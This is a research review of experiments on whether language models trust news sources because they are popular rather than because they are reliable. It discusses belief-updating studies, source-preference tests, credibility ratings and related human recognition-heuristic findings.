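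Critics object that people don't follow recognition so rigidly. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, describe an experiment by Oppenheimer that paired invented cities such as "Heingjing" with real places known for reasons other than their size, such as Chernobyl. Students judged the real place larger less than half the time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply that recognition has no measurable validity when one of the cities doesn't exist.

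In another experiment, Richter and Späth told German participants that some familiar American cities had no international airport. Participants chose the familiar city 82% of the time, compared with 95% when they had no information about airports. Richter and Späth concluded that people weigh recognition against other evidence. Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out that most individuals still chose the familiar city almost every time, so the averages could combine two groups who use different strategies.

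People also seem to rely on recognition more when it is a better cue. In Pohl's study of Swiss cities, recognition predicted population in 86% of pairs, and participants followed it 89% of the time. It predicted distance from the centre of Switzerland in only 51% of pairs, and participants' answers agreed with it 54% of the time. Time pressure may weaken this adjustment. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) cites work by Pachur and Hertwig in which people under time pressure gave recognised objects higher values even when recognition was a poor cue.

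*A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* questions whether comparisons of city sizes tell us much about less orderly situations. This objection also applies to the parallel with news sites, since there is no official figure for an outlet's reliability as there is for a city's population.

### Four explanations of trust in popular sources

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models change their answers slightly more for popular outlets than for obscure ones. One possible cause is a learned shortcut, in which a model gives an outlet more weight simply because it is famous. The best evidence for this shortcut would be a model that still favours the famous outlet when it has good evidence that an obscure one is equally reliable.

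The model could also be making a sound inference from incomplete knowledge, as in the example with 60% and 30%. If so, popularity should count for less as the model learns more about an outlet, and for almost nothing once the prompt supplies a long accuracy record. Its weight should also match how well it actually predicts reliability. If exposure predicts reliability as poorly as visitor numbers do, a model that updates twice as much for popular outlets goes far beyond the evidence.

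A third possibility is that familiar names get more weight regardless of the source's quality. Goldstein and Gigerenzer produced a similar effect by repeatedly showing 16 residents of Munich the names of American cities over four weeks. In the final session, when participants had to choose between a city they had first encountered in the experiment and one whose name was new to them, they judged the repeated name to be the larger city 74.3% of the time, although they had been given no information about the cities' populations.

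If familiarity explains a model's behaviour, its updates should follow exposure more closely than popularity, and even notorious outlets should produce large updates. Researchers could also train a model on many neutral sentences that mention an invented outlet, then check whether the outlet's claims receive more weight. They would need to separate familiarity from knowledge. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) offers a method that counts a model as recognising a name only if it produces a specific fact it could not have guessed. An earlier method scored answers by how much information they covered, which rewarded longer answers.

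Finally, the model could be imitating how people write about famous outlets. If writers often repeat a large newspaper's claims without question, a model that continues such text will do the same. The size of the updates should then depend on how writers treat an outlet, so a famous tabloid that most of them mock should have little influence. The effect should also be stronger when the prompt resembles a news article rather than a table of figures. A training experiment could test this with two invented outlets that are equally accurate and appear equally often, but where writers accept the claims of only one. If the model then trusted that outlet more, imitation would be the likely cause.

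More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, a model could acquire a shortcut through imitation. It could also make sound inferences about some outlets while responding to mere familiarity with others. The difference matters because supplying accuracy records should correct a model that lacks information, but may not help if fame affects the model's answer even when it has those records.

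### What a balanced test set can show

Researchers can separate popularity from reliability by choosing test sources for which the two are unrelated. At each of three levels of popularity, Ashkinaze and colleagues chose 22 sites with high reliability scores and 22 with lower scores. A model that responds only to reliability should update by about the same amount on average at each level, so larger updates for popular sites show that the model relies on popularity or on something closely related to it.

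These results do not show that the model is irrational. It learned from text about a world in which popular outlets may be more reliable. Each trial gives it one source and no feedback, so it cannot detect that the researchers balanced the test. If the 60% and 30% were correct in the wider world, a model with no other information should still update by 24 and 12 in the balanced test, even though half of the outlets in each group are reliable.

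Pohl found similar behaviour in people. Recognition is a useful cue to the heights of the largest mountains, but he selected mountains for which it was hardly better than chance. Participants still followed recognition much of the time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein suggest that people may assume that items were selected at random unless something makes them suspicious.

An experiment on trust also needs to control for what the model knows about each source, as Lehmann and colleagues did in their comparisons of rivers and cities.

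### Sources that the model rates correctly

The decisive test is whether a model still gives weight to popularity when it rates a source's reliability correctly. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the human example of Bernard Madoff, the financier who ran an enormous fraud. People recognise his name but do not infer that he was a reputable money manager, because they have direct knowledge of his reputation.

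To run the test, researchers would ask a model to rate many sites in separate conversations, using several wordings, and keep the sites whose ratings are stable and close to the expert scores. They would then compare how the model updates when the same claims come from famous and obscure sites with equal ratings.

A model that judged every site by its fame would rate famous reliable sites and obscure unreliable ones correctly, so correct ratings on those sites are not enough to show that a model isn't relying on fame.

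With enough sites, researchers can calculate a *partial correlation*, which estimates how updates (U) relate to popularity (P) when the model's own ratings (R) stay fixed:

(ρ_UP − ρ_UR × ρ_PR) / √((1 − ρ_UR²)(1 − ρ_PR²))

Suppose the correlation is 0.3 between updates and popularity, 0.6 between updates and ratings, and 0.5 between popularity and ratings. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, so the ratings fully account for the apparent effect of popularity. If the correlation between updates and ratings were only 0.2, the partial correlation would be about 0.24, and popularity would keep most of its apparent effect. In one prompt, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate the source before answering, but their main results do not include this calculation.

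Such a result could still be misleading. If the ratings imprecisely measure the information the model has about a site, popularity may seem to matter only because it carries some of what the ratings miss. A model may also rate a site correctly in one conversation but fail to recall that information in another, much as Calderon and colleagues found with stored facts. Researchers can reduce both problems by putting a long accuracy record in the prompt, next to the famous or obscure name.

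If popularity then stops affecting the model's judgments, the model was probably using it to fill gaps in its knowledge. If popularity still affects them as much as before, sound inference is no longer a good explanation. The experiments with invented outlets would still be needed to measure how much of the effect comes from familiarity or imitation.

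## Belief-updating experiments: source popularity against source reliability

The idea that language models treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness comes from an experiment that Ashkinaze and colleagues published in July 2026. They tested 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials. In each trial, they asked a model for a number, told it what number a news site had given, and asked again.

### Questions, sites and claims

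The 4,248 questions came from five collections. Two were existing sets of trivia and everyday facts, and a third contained real search queries, for which the researchers looked up the answers by hand. They built the other two from American survey data and World Bank statistics, because models were unlikely to have memorised details such as the share of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973.

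The 132 news sites formed six groups of 22, combining three levels of popularity with two of reliability. The researchers used only news sites because these could plausibly report on many subjects. They set the cutoff between high and low reliability at 0.7 on the scale from Lin and colleagues. They chose three popularity levels because the sites' Open PageRank scores clustered around three peaks.

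Each claim was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, so about four out of five claims were false. Reliable sites were wrong as often as unreliable ones. This is unrealistic, but it separates a model's response to the site from its response to the claim.

### One trial, step by step

Suppose the true answer is 100 and the model first answers 110. The researchers double the true answer and tell the model that a certain site listed 200. The model now answers 150.

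- The update is |110 − 150| = 40.
- The claim's *improvement* on the prior answer is |110 − 100| − |200 − 100| = 10 − 100 = −90.

The improvement is the error of the model's first answer minus the error of the claim. It is negative here because the claim is further from the truth than the first answer was. By moving towards the claim, the model increased its error from 10 to 50.

*Source discernment* compares the updates with the sites' reliability. *Truth discernment* is the rank correlation between the update and the improvement, so it is high if a model updates a lot on helpful claims and only a little on harmful ones. A model that ignores the relevant property should score about 0 on either measure.

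Two further measures are easier to interpret. *Correct defence* is the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps after hearing a false claim. *Reliability propensity* is the share of trial pairs, matched on question and multiplier, in which the more reliable site produced the larger update. Ties count as half, so chance is 0.5.

### Whether users want these properties

Ashkinaze and colleagues also surveyed 299 American chatbot users, recruited to match the population by age and sex. Participants read each principle with an example and rated their agreement from 1 to 9. After finding an inconsistency in the example for source discernment, the researchers ran a second wave and used only its 144 responses for that principle. The average rating was 8.09, and 96% of these participants rated it above the midpoint. More than four fifths said they would trust a chatbot less, and use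 it less, if it violated the principle.

The survey had no question about whether popularity should count when a chatbot has no other information about a site. Its results therefore support using reliability as the intended signal, but don't show that users would object to popularity as a substitute.

Although 93% of participants endorsed truth discernment, it is a more debatable standard, because a model doesn't have the true answer when it updates its belief. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that researchers should judge an update by the evidence available to the model at the time, since credible evidence can point to a wrong answer. Source discernment mostly avoids this objection, because a model may have learned something about the site during training.

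### Results by model

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.043 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.043 | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.030 | 0.001 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.036 | 0.048 | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
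| GPT-5 mini | 0.032 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.034 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.029 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.019 | −0.007 | 54% |

No model's source discernment was above 0.06, and every model's reliability propensity was 0.51 or 0.52, very close to chance. The highest possible propensity was probably below 1, because models kept their first answer in 48.4% of all trials. If keeping the first answer depended only on the question and the claim, a model that otherwise always moved further for the more reliable site would score 0.5 × 0.484 + 0.516 ≈ 0.76.

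The source discernment figures in the table seem to combine all five prompts in the experiment, including two that told the model to give more weight to reliable sources. The published margin of error for each model is about ±0.008, which requires roughly 60,000 trials, and the total of 670,000 trials comes to about 52,000 per model across all five prompts. Source discernment could be even lower with the plain prompt alone. In a later check with 2,000 plain-prompt trials per model, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.029 and GPT-5 mini scored 0.023, and neither score was distinguishable from zero.

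When models were wrong at first and changed their answers, they moved away from the truth slightly more often (22.1% of all trials) than towards it (21.3%), partly because many of the claims were false. The ratio of helpful to harmful updates tended to be higher on question sets where the models' first answers were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.58 across 65 combinations of model and question set.

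### Larger and newer models

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared four pairs of larger and smaller models and four pairs of newer and older ones. The larger or newer model had higher truth discernment in seven of the eight pairs. The exception was Qwen2.5, whose 14-billion-parameter version scored 0.172 lower than its 7-billion-parameter version.

Source discernment rose in only three comparisons. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5 scored 0.025 lower than GPT-4o, and the other four differences could be due to chance. Larger and newer models therefore improved on sources in some comparisons but not consistently, so the researchers' summary that they did not improve is a little too strong.

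One explanation the researchers suggest is that truth discernment benefits from better general reasoning, while source discernment depends on knowledge about particular sites. The measure may also have lowered the strongest models' scores. A model that knows the answer should ignore a false claim from any site, and if it never updates, its source discernment can't be measured. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers, so it had fewer opportunities than weaker models to treat sites differently.

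### How small 0.07 and 0.03 are

Across all models, the size of the update correlated at 0.07 with the site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. The claim that models rely on popularity about twice as much as on reliability is based on these two correlations. Because they are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.

Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variance in one ranking that the other accounts for. Popularity accounts for about 0.5% (0.07²) of the variance in update ranks, and reliability for about 0.1% (0.03²). In random pairs of trials, the more popular site produces the larger update roughly 52% of the time and the more reliable site roughly 51%, assuming bivariate normal relationships.

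The comparison is between a very weak effect and an even weaker one. If models had relied heavily on popularity in this experiment, the first correlation should have been much higher, unless something else in the data masked the effect.

The units of the answers could have kept the correlation low. An update is a difference between two numbers, and a correct answer might be 8 for one question and several million for another, so the ranking of updates depends largely on the question. For example, suppose updates range evenly over six powers of ten, and a popular site always produces twice the update that an obscure site would. Doubling covers only 0.3 of those six powers, or 5% of the range, so the correlation between popularity and update size would be only about 0.09.

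This example is extreme, and the real data is probably less scattered, but it shows that a popularity correlation of 0.07 is compatible with a noticeable effect on individual questions. The matched pairs rule this out for reliability, because they compare answers to the same question and still give results close to chance. The researchers report the effect of popularity only as a correlation, so a matched comparison of popular and obscure sites would be a useful addition, which their data should already allow.

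### An untested conjecture

Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the stronger response to popularity "could be a case of shortcut learning", in which popularity serves as a learned proxy for trustworthiness. Their experiment did not test this idea.

The experiment shows how trained models respond to source names, but not how training produced that response. The correlations could result from sound inference based on incomplete knowledge, mere familiarity with a name, or imitation of how people write about famous outlets.

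The balanced choice of sites makes it unlikely that reliability explains the popularity effect. But the balance is based on expert ratings, and models may rate the same sites differently.

### Misjudging a site or ignoring the judgement

A model may show low source discernment because it is wrong about which sites are reliable, or because it judges them correctly but doesn't use that judgement when it changes its answer. To distinguish these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving its new answer, and told it to update significantly for highly reliable sources and minimally for less reliable ones.

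Across individual sites, the models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the expert scores, so the ratings were partly accurate but contained many errors. The models' belief updates correlated at 0.089 with the expert scores and at 0.46 with the models' own ratings. Because 0.46 is far below 1, the researchers concluded that models often don't apply their own ratings when updating.

That conclusion needs a different comparison, because even a model that applied its ratings perfectly would not reach 1. The right update also depends on how far the claim is from the model's first answer. Suppose a model moves by exactly its rating times this distance. It then moves by 9 for a site rated 0.9 whose claim is 10 away, and by 30 for a site rated 0.3 whose claim is 100 away. The less trusted site produces the larger update even though the model used both ratings correctly.

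The ratings may also depend on the claim, because the model sees the claim first. If a number looks absurd, the model may give the site a low rating and then make a small update, which would raise the correlation of 0.46 even if the model knew nothing about the site. The other two figures are consistent with this. If expert reliability affected updates only through the models' ratings, its correlation with the updates should be about 0.41 × 0.46 ≈ 0.19, but it was 0.089. Part of the gap could arise because comparing ratings site by site can remove random variation that remains in individual trials.

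The same approach may explain the effect of popularity. A correlation of 0.07 / 0.46 ≈ 0.15 between popularity and the models' reliability ratings would be enough to produce the whole effect. This estimate is rough, because 0.46 comes from one prompt and 0.07 apparently from all five. Still, models would only have to rate popular sites slightly too high. Popularity might then influence the models only through their judgement of reliability. That could still be a shortcut, but accurate information about the sites would probably correct it.

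Other experiments support the idea that models don't always use what they have learned about sources. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), all the models could identify the better sources but still accepted claims from the worst ones, even when instructed to ignore them. This gap was considerably smaller in reasoning models and sometimes absent.

### Changes to the prompt

The plain prompt states what the site said and asks, "What do you think now?" Ashkinaze and colleagues compared it with four alternatives:

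- The reliability prompt, which asked for a rating first, improved source discernment.
- The defence prompt asked whether the first answer had been correct, and models then kept more of their correct answers.
- The step-by-step prompt asked for reasoning without mentioning reliability, and improved two of the measures related to truth.
- The Bayesian prompt described the task as combining a prior belief with new evidence, weighted by the reliability of the source. It improved source discernment, but models made such large updates that truth discernment fell and they abandoned more correct answers.

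The researchers recommend adding such instructions to systems that search the web, but the benefit for source discernment is modest. Even with the reliability prompt, discernment reached only 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the rank variance. The Bayesian result also shows that a model can become more sensitive to sources while becoming less accurate.

A cautious model could reasonably discount a plain statement that a site "said" something, whatever the site, because it resembles hearsay. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini two other versions. In one, they told the model that it had searched the web and verified what the site said, and in the other, they presented the claim as a search result.

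| Model | Plain prompt | Verified by search | Search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

None of these source discernment values differed significantly from zero or from the plain prompt's value. Each has a margin of about ±0.044, so the check rules out a large improvement but not a small one. It also involved only two small models and did not measure the effect of popularity.

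Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, found that the wording used to introduce new information affects how much models update. He gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a conclusion was. He then added a sentence that made the conclusion more or less likely, introducing it with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the average movement in the expected direction by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points in 13 of 15 model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

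This is consistent with the earlier check, because a model can discount hearsay from every site by the same proportion, which makes all updates smaller but leaves their order unchanged. Jhang's speaker was also anonymous, so his experiment does not show whether a famous name would reduce the discount.

### Limits of the experiment

Open PageRank measures links between websites. An old newspaper archive may have more links than a site that reaches millions of people through social media. Sites may also link to an outlet because they consider it accurate, so links could contain some evidence of quality that the expert scores miss. Neither links nor visits measure exposure, which a popularity shortcut would most directly depend on.

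A model that has never encountered a site can still respond to words in its address, such as "times" or "patriot". If popular sites more often have names that sound like established newspapers, part of the popularity effect could be a response to the wording. Researchers could measure this by testing invented names with the same features.

The 132 sites also limit how far the results generalise. The published margins of error are about as narrow as if every trial were independent, but each site appears in thousands of trials. If a few famous sites had unusual reputations, more trials with the same sites would not correct for them. To estimate the uncertainty properly, the researchers would have to treat the site as the unit of analysis, for example by repeatedly resampling the sites and recalculating both correlations.

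All the questions had numerical answers, because the measures require a distance between the claim and the truth. Many of the answers are not news, and a newspaper's reliability is much less relevant to the number of legs on a spider than to an election result. Source discernment might be higher for claims about recent events, where a model has little knowledge of its own and has to depend on the source. Each claim was also a single line, without the article, date or evidence that a search system could retrieve.

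The models in the experiment are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-5 was the newest OpenAI model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only Anthropic model.

### Plausible and implausible claims

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) offers a different reason why models may show little source discernment. In more than ten million trials with 12 models, a model's response to a suggested answer depended heavily on the probability the model had already given that answer.

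Kawada and Kellis describe belief updating with odds. Before a model sees the suggestion, it may assign its own answer 100 times the probability of the suggested one. The model raises these odds to some power, and the source then shifts them towards the suggestion by some factor. For a perfectly rational model, the power is 1. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured powers of 0.20 to 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their initial odds.

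Raising the odds to the power 0.4 shrinks odds of 100 to 1 against a suggestion to 100^0.4 ≈ 6 to 1, and odds of 10,000 to 1 to about 40 to 1. If a source then shifts the odds by a factor of 10 toward the suggestion in both cases, the model accepts the first suggestion and rejects the second.

The claims in the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues ranged from one third to three times the true answer, so their plausibility must have varied greatly. This would have weakened the correlation between updates and any property of the site. It helps explain why the correlations with popularity and reliability are both small, but not why the one with popularity is larger.

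Kawada and Kellis also found that a model's ability to check a suggestion does not always affect its answer. In one group of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a suggestion in a separate check still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the correlation of 0.46 that models fail to apply their judgements, because both conditions used the same suggestion.

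### Related tests on models from 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of popularity and reliability on newer models, but several experiments from 2026 test whether such models respond to reliability when the prompt provides it.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote scenarios in which two sources disagree and one has a better record of past accuracy. They then swapped the two records, leaving everything else unchanged, and measured how far this shifted the model's choices. A shift of 100 percentage points means the model always followed the better record, and 0 means the swap made no difference overall. They also asked the model, in separate requests, which source had the better record.

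| Model | Identified the better record | Shift after exchanging records (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

This design avoids the main problems with the 0.46 figure, because the claims stay the same and the model identifies the better source in a separate conversation. A model can know almost perfectly which source is better and still ignore that knowledge, rely on it completely, or do anything in between. But a low shift isn't always a failure. GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the records, but its choices shifted by 70.2 points depending on whether reports came from independent evidence, and independent evidence is also a good reason to believe a claim.

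Explicit instructions helped here too. When Zhang and colleagues supplemented an organised list of the facts with a principle for weighing evidence, the effect of the records rose by 39.2 points in one Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and by 47.2 points in another. A smaller Qwen model showed no comparable gain.

Shapira and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took multiple-choice questions that a model had already answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong option, and stated how often its source had been right before. All else being equal, models adopted the wrong option more often as the stated accuracy rose. They also adopted an answer especially often when a lookup tool returned it, but most did so nearly as often when a user reported the tool's answer. This fits the finding by Ashkinaze and colleagues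 that presenting a claim as a search result made little difference.

Labels can have a similar effect even when the prompt gives no track record for the source. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), the same answers shifted models' judgements much more when the prompt attributed them to human experts than when it attributed them to friends or other language models. The expert-labelled answers were no better on average, so the label alone explains the larger shift.

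Shapira and colleagues also found that, given a mixture of correct and incorrect suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of those from users and 27% of those from more credible sources, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 is harder both to mislead and to correct. A model like this could show a small popularity effect simply because it seldom changes its answer, which complicates comparisons between models.

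These newer experiments use anonymous or generic sources, so they test how models use reliability when no famous name competes with it. Their results make it unlikely that current models are generally insensitive to reliability. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, however, a model had to recall a site's reliability from its name, and no result from 2026 shows that the newest models do this better. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tests how models respond to names by making them choose between conflicting sources, which avoids comparing updates measured in different units.

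## Choice and rating experiments: which sources models prefer

Researchers can also ask a model to choose between two sources or to score each one. A *stated preference* is the source the model names when asked which is better. A *revealed preference* is the source whose claim or article the model selects during another task, such as answering a question.

### Invented newspapers with printed circulation figures

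*Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 openly available models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, building, product or other subject. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two. Each of the 7,440 pairs appeared in both orders.

The researchers also invented the sources. They named the newspapers by inserting fictional places into common patterns from real American titles, such as a place name followed by "Herald", so no model could have learned anything about these particular newspapers in training.

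The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability of an answer. If a model gives one value a probability of 55% without sources and 70% with them, the preference is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes the effect of any tendency the model has to favour a particular value or position.

To vary popularity, they printed a circulation figure next to each newspaper, 100 to 5,000 for one and 25,000 to 600,000 for the other. Social media accounts had either 1 to 99 followers or 1,000 to 999,999. All 13 models tended to prefer the more popular source. The paper plots the size of this effect for each model but does not give the numbers.

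The researchers repeated the newspaper test with the numbers labelled "Article ID" instead of "circulation" to check whether the models favoured any larger number. The preference disappeared, which shows that the models responded to what the number meant.

### How much circulation should count

The two newspapers differed only in their circulation and their made-up names. When a model must choose between equally plausible values, even very weak evidence is a good enough reason to pick one. The direction of the preference therefore cannot show that the models used a shortcut, but the size of the preference could.

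Suppose again that reliable outlets are right 95% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. If 60% of popular outlets and 30% of obscure ones are reliable, a popular outlet is right 79% of the time and an obscure one 67%. When the two disagree, exactly one is right and their errors are independent, the popular outlet is right with a probability of

0.79 × 0.33 / (0.79 × 0.33 + 0.21 × 0.67) ≈ 65%.

A model that starts at 50% should therefore move by 15 points. But the web traffic data from Bhadani and colleagues suggested shares closer to 46.5% and 43.5%. With those shares, the popular outlet is right about 51.5% of the time, so the model should move by only 1.5 points. If circulation predicts accuracy as poorly as web traffic did, a model that moves by 15 points relies on circulation far too much.

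### Repeated claims

The models also responded strongly to repetition. They usually preferred government agencies to social media users, so the researchers tested whether extra support for the user's claim would change this. The table gives the average change in preference.

| Support for the social media claim | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 |
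| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |

With either kind of repeated table, all the models came to prefer the social media claim. With two users named above a single table, they still preferred the government agency. A second copy from the same user had about five times the effect of naming a second user, even though only the second user's agreement adds any evidence. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the popularity result, because relying on the surface cue would lead to a different result from relying on the real evidence.

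Repetition could also benefit famous outlets indirectly. If other sites copy their reports more often, a search may return the same claim several times.

Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the problem, but only the largest Llama model fully returned to its original order of preference. The researchers then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to give the same answers with and without a repeated table, and combined this with an instruction to consider credibility. When a claim from a government agency competed with one that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The original preference for the agency fell much less, from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

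The improvement carried over to other types of source, although the training examples contained only newspapers and individuals. But the method is designed to preserve a model's existing source preferences, so it would probably preserve a preference for large newspapers too.

### Real names: stated and revealed preferences

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 mini and smaller open models, using the names of real news outlets, scientific journals and online shops. To find stated preferences for news, they named two outlets and asked which had higher journalistic standards. To find revealed preferences, they presented two articles with the same content in different words, labelled each with an outlet, and asked which the model would publish.

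For each outlet, they calculated the percentage of comparisons it won. The standard deviation of these percentages shows how much the outlets' names mattered. It is 0 if every outlet wins half of its comparisons. If a model ranks 60 outlets in a perfectly consistent order, the percentages are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is about 29.

| Model | Stated preferences | Revealed preferences |
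|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.7 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 10.7 |

When asked directly, most of these models ranked the outlets with almost perfect consistency. The names had a smaller but still considerable influence when the models chose between articles. The two 8-billion-parameter models in the table come from the same pretrained network and differ only in their later training, but their revealed preferences had standard deviations of 19.0 and 4.1. Fine-tuning can therefore greatly change how much a name affects a model's choices.

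Models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly, but their choices also depended on the subject. When the models chose papers for a seminar, they picked the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was medicine and 19% if it was computer vision. A model that responded only to the journal's fame would have chosen it about equally often for both subjects. The models adjusted less for subject when choosing between news outlets, perhaps because most outlets cover many subjects.

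The form of a name also mattered. GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used its name, but in only 53% of those that used its account name on the social network X. The organisation was equally popular in both cases. The model seems to have had a favourable association with the name but not with the account name.

Khan and colleagues also counted the documents in ten public collections of training text that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but ranked low with the models, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. This is evidence against the simplest version of the exposure explanation, in which a model trusts an outlet because its name often occurs near words about quality. However, the researchers did not have the models' own training text, and a count for one phrase may differ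 greatly from a name's total exposure.

### Followers, age and citations

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues replaced the names with credentials, such as the number of followers on X or the founding year. For journals, they used the h5-index, the largest number h such that h articles from the past five years have at least h citations each. All the models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index.

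Follower counts had no such consistent effect, as some models preferred sources with more followers and others preferred fewer. GPT-4.1 mini seemed to favour fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher counts when it chose between articles. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age and its founding year, although the two contain the same information.

These results limit what we can conclude from the unanimous preference for popular sources in *Whose Facts Win?*. In that experiment, the models chose between factual claims, and the two sources' popularity figures were always far apart. Khan and colleagues used the real follower counts of news outlets and asked about journalistic standards. The results may differ because a large following seems more relevant to whether a claim is true than to how well an outlet practises journalism, but neither experiment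 tested this explanation.

### A cue in the prompt or an association from training

A follower count tests how a model uses a *stated cue*, which is information given in the prompt. The model must have learned in training what followers are and why they might matter, but it doesn't need to know anything about the source itself. The newspapers in *Whose Facts Win?* were invented, so the preference can't be explained by exposure to their names in training. The experiment therefore separates popularity from reliability, but only when the prompt states the popularity.

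Showing a model only an outlet's name tests a *learned association*. If the model prefers the BBC to another outlet given only their names, the preference must come from its training, including what it learned about the words in the names. The model could have learned that the BBC is famous, that it is accurate, or that writers usually quote it approvingly. The name experiments by Khan and colleagues do not separate these possibilities, because the famous and obscure outlets also differed in reputation, age and political leaning.

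A model could rely on a printed circulation figure but ignore how often it had encountered a name, or the reverse. The results with printed figures therefore do not confirm that exposure caused the weak correlation of 0.07 between popularity and belief updates.

Neither study put a record of past accuracy next to the popularity figure. The results show that models can treat popularity as a reason for trust, but not that popularity would outweigh direct evidence of reliability.

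A source label can also change a model's judgement for reasons unrelated to popularity or trustworthiness. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Germani and Spitale asked four models how far they agreed with statements on political and social topics. Agreement fell when the researchers attributed the same statements to a Chinese person, even in a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A model's preference for one named outlet over another could similarly reflect the outlets' nationality or politics.

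### Ratings from a web address

The largest rating study is *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023), which the researchers expanded in 2025. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked each model to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if it didn't know the site. They compared the scores with the expert ratings from Lin and colleagues.

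On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.50 with the expert ratings. Individual correlations ranged from 0.45 for o1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B to 0.55 for GPT-4o. If popularity predicts expert ratings as weakly as it did in the data from Bhadani and colleagues, the scores of a model that rated sites only by popularity would have a correlation close to zero with the expert ratings. The models must therefore have learned something else about the sites.

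They agreed with one another far more than with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.79. The partial correlation formula shows how much of this agreement remains after accounting for the expert ratings:

(0.79 − 0.50 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.72

So the models share a strong tendency that the expert ratings do not explain. It could include a preference for popular sites. It could also include a political bias, since seven of the nine models gave left-leaning American outlets higher scores, relative to the experts' ratings, than right-leaning ones. Or the models may have learned the same accurate information that the experts missed.

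Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of the sites from their training text, because the models' explanations often call highly rated sites well established and reputable. These explanations mix an outlet's standing ("well established") with something closer to its quality ("reputable"). Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decoding AI Judgment* that researchers still know little about how models make these judgements.

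### Little-known sites

Yang and Menczer divided the sites into ten groups by popularity to test the effect of obscurity. In every model, refusals to give a rating were more common for obscure sites than for popular ones. Among models from the same company, larger ones refused more often than smaller ones. These refusals are a reasonable response to missing information.

The models' agreement with the experts showed no clear relationship with a site's popularity. This is good but limited evidence that the models' knowledge extends beyond famous sites. The comparison leaves out obscure sites that a model declined to rate, so the ones that remain are probably those it had the most information about. The study also excluded sites outside the 5.5 million most popular on the web.

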